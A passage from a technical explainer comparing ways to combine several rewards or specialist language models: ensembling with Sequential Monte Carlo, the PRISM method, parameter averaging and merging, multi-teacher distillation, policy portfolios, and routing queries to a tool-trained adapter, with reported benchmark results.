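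The gap can be much larger in real text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that were likely after both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too little weight to "Carl Sagan" and too much to "a great guy", because "a" is a reasonable next word after both openings. They then scored 200 completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the product of whole-response probabilities, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

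Sequential Monte Carlo, the method in the paper's title, reduces the error by writing several responses in parallel. It regularly reweights the unfinished responses by how well they fit the product, then drops poor ones and copies good ones. With ten responses at a time, combining two prompts or two models usually beat the better of the two alone, except on MMLU. Accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation of a product was closer. But to use this setup, a chat assistant would have to write ten responses for every one it sends.

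### PRISM

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* builds the product into training with a method named PRISM. It has one positive policy for each reward, which learns what that reward favours, and one negative policy, which learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. The combined policy is

π_new ∝ ∏ (π_k⁺)^(α_k) / (π⁻)^γ

where the α weights minus γ must equal 1. Dividing by the negative policy makes its typical failures less likely.

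Separate models for all of these would be expensive, so PRISM uses one language model with a different learned prefix for each policy. A prefix is a short set of trainable vectors that the program supplies along with the prompt. Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the combined policy.
2. Score them on every reward, and compare each score with the group's average for that reward.
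3. Update each positive policy on its own reward, changing both its prefix and the shared model.
4. Update the negative policy, changing only its prefix.

Because of step 3, the rewards still compete for the same weights, even though the program never adds the rewards together. The exact product formula assumes a fixed reference policy, but PRISM uses the latest combined policy as the reference in each round.

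#### Format and accuracy

One experiment trained models on science questions with one reward for a correct answer and another for the correct format. The table shows the percentage scores on GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions. The last column requires both a correct answer and the correct format. One baseline, *GDPO*, normalizes each reward before adding them.

| Model | Training | Correct format | Accuracy | Both |
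|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 0.0 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| | Summed rewards | 17.0 | 29.5 | 6.3 |
| | *GDPO* | 26.3 | 28.4 | 8.7 |
| | PRISM | 81.3 | 33.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None | 37.3 | 27.2 | 10.5 |
| | Summed rewards | 77.5 | 27.9 | 21.2 |
| | *GDPO* | 76.6 | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| | PRISM | 88.0 | 29.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 48.0 | 33.9 | 16.5 |
| | Summed rewards | 88.0 | 29.9 | 27.5 |
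| | *GDPO* | 85.9 | 29.9 | 26.8 |
| | PRISM | 88.2 | 31.9 | 28.6 |

The largest model learned the format with summed rewards but lost 4 points of accuracy, compared with 2 points under PRISM. The test has 448 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, and PRISM's lead over summed rewards amounts to nine questions. PRISM's clearest advantage is in learning the format, especially with the DeepSeek model.

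For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the paper reports that PRISM leads the best baseline by 8.0 points, averaged over GPQA and an easier science test. That lead is based on a GPQA average of 58.45 for PRISM, but the three scores used for that average have a mean of 47.6. With the corrected average, the lead is about 2.6 points.

#### Tool calls

A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to call tools, with rewards for correct calls, correct format and longer reasoning. Ignoring format, calls were correct 53.5 percent of the time with PRISM, 52.1 with GDPO, 51.3 with summed rewards and 49.3 before training. But on queries contributed by real users, PRISM scored 62.2 percent, lower than the 68.0 percent with summed rewards.

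Removing any one part of PRISM lowered the overall figure by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The largest drop came when each policy learned from its own responses instead of the combined policy's. So policies seem to work together slightly better when trained together, which counts against combining models that different teams trained separately.

The weights did work as controls. In every case, raising one reward's weight from 0.25 to 0.55 improved the quality that reward measured. In one example, a user wanted to buy two cinema tickets. The model called the purchasing tool with the right details when correctness had most of the weight, but wrote a well-formatted call to a showtimes lookup tool when format did.

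With three rewards, the program runs four copies of the prompt through the model at once. The average response took 2.12 seconds instead of 2.01, but computation roughly quadrupled, so a busy service could handle fewer users with the same hardware. The experiments used at most three rewards, all hand-written or learned from preferences, and didn't measure performance on unrelated queries.

### Running several models or averaging their weights

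Shi and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined them by adding their logits. With equal weights, this gave 12.8 percent more reward than averaging the models' parameters. For harmlessness and humour together, it did worse than training a new model on the summed reward. It also requires keeping several models in memory, though they reduced the memory needed by storing each one as a small adapter.

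Averaging parameters produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. This is called rewarded soups, after a 2023 paper by Ramé and colleagues. With two policies, each parameter of the merged model is w times its value in one plus 1 − w times its value in the other. This differs from averaging logits, because a model's logits aren't a linear function of its parameters. Shi and colleagues proved that the optimal policy for the summed reward needn't lie on the line between the separate models.

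#### How well does averaging work?

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) reports three tests in which averaging the models once, at the end of training (a rewarded soup), did about as well as training on the summed reward. The paper's own method averages the models repeatedly during training and restarts each from the average. Averaging after every step would amount to training on the summed reward. The table shows mean scores, which are comparable only within a row.

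| Task | Summed rewards | Averaged once | Averaged repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

For the summaries, the merging methods had an extra advantage, because Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the best.

Those models shared a task and differed only in their rewards. Merging models that learned different tasks is riskier. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, trained separate Llama-3.1-8B models on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged them in pairs. Averaging the parameters reduced performance by an average of 22 percent for models trained with SFT and 17 percent for those trained with reinforcement learning. With TIES, which discards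 small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in their direction, the losses were 19 and 7 percent. Reinforcement learning had changed the parameters much less, so there was less to conflict. But even with reinforcement learning, the logic puzzle score fell from 85.2 to 64.6 with TIES and to 37.8 with plain averaging.

Plain averaging also shrinks changes found in only one model. If training changed a parameter in only one of three models, averaging cuts that change to a third. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) merged three agents trained for coding, tool use and long documents. Reinforcement learning had changed 3.2 percent of the coding agent's parameters and about half of the parameters in each of the other two. The merging method kept changes found in only one agent at full strength or slightly above, and averaged only the parameters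 that had changed in several agents.

Their merged model averaged 66.6 over 12 tests, compared with 60.0 for TIES and 57.8 for the best single agent. On one kind of tool call, it beat the tool agent by 70.8 percent to 58.3, but the test had only 24 questions, so the difference was three correct answers. On another kind, a simpler merge that added scaled parameter changes scored 69.5 percent against the tool agent's 89.0, which shows that simple merging can lose much of a new skill.

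### Training one model to imitate the specialists

Developers can also use the separate policies as teachers. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation works like the method Cui and colleagues studied, except that a different specialist scores the student model's tokens on each kind of prompt. Each specialist's log-probabilities then serve as a recovered reward on its own prompts. For the chat assistant, the SFT model could be the teacher for condolence letters and a tool-trained policy the teacher for arithmetic, so developers wouldn't have to add the two rewards together.

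Recent commercial-scale models use this approach. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, including ones for tool use, instruction following and safety, with each prompt assigned to one of them. It argues that adding a specialist's original reward again is largely redundant because the reward is "already implicit in its distribution". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation, which is close to the division the chat assistant needs.

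*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining six specialist models that had moved far from their common starting model through SFT and reinforcement learning. On average, each specialist had gained 3.6 points in its own area. The table shows how much of that gain the combined models kept.

| Method | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|
| Averaging parameters | 24.1% |
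| TIES | 42.3% |
| Plain distillation | 30.0% |
| Full method | 97.0% |

Averaging left the model slightly worse than the starting model at agentic tasks and general reasoning. The full method still starts distillation from the averaged model, because its likely next tokens overlapped more with the specialists'. It trains on prompts that a specialist can answer and the starting model can't. It also uses a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher on prompts the starting model already handled, which Liang and colleagues compare to a KL penalty. A short final stage trains again on skills that still lag.

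A model trained only to imitate its teachers may struggle to outperform them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation from four specialists quickly approached their average score and then levelled off. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all four tasks improved more slowly but finished about 3 points above that average. Distillation also gives up the adjustable weights, since it produces a single fixed model.

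### Preparing a few settings in advance

Adjustable weights are useful only if someone can choose them. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting.

Their search relies on the fact that a fixed policy's total score changes along a straight line as the weights change. The best achievable score is the highest of all these lines, so between any two weightings it can't rise above the straight line connecting their best scores. If the best scores are 1.0 at one weighting and 2.0 at another, no policy can score more than 1.5 halfway between them. If an existing policy scores 1.45 there, training another could gain at most 0.05, so the developer can skip that training.

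In a test with three rewards, the search obtained policies for 14 of 61 candidate weightings and kept 6. With four rewards, it trained policies for 11 or 12 of 14,911 candidates and kept 5. The savings were small with only two rewards, where some searches trained a policy for all 13 weightings.

When weights are evenly spaced, two settings can give nearly the same result. In a safety example, equal weights produced almost the same answer as putting all the weight on safety, while weights of 0.70 and 0.30 produced a clearly different one. The portfolio's guarantee covers only the qualities that the rewards measure.

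### Switching the calculator off

Keeping the tool-trained policy separate lets the program send a request for a condolence letter to the original SFT model. General performance on that request can't fall, because that model hasn't changed, whereas summing the rewards can't guarantee this. An adapter avoids the need for a second full model, since the program can run the same frozen model with or without it.

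The protection depends on the accuracy of the router, the program that decides which policy answers. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 prompts are target queries. A router that recognizes 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would send 4,500 target queries and 1,900 other queries to the tool-trained policy, so about 30 percent of the prompts that policy received would be misrouted. The remaining 500 target queries would go to the unchanged model, which would guess instead of using the calculator. Still, 98 percent of non-target queries would go to the unchanged model, and the developer could improve the router without retraining either policy.

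Some prompts mix both kinds of task, such as a request for a condolence letter and the cost of 40 wreaths. The tool-trained policy would then write the letter too, so it still needs a recovered reward or a KL penalty during training. The router also has to distinguish 347 × 28, which needs the calculator, from 2 + 2, which doesn't. The calculator reward was supposed to teach the model this same distinction.
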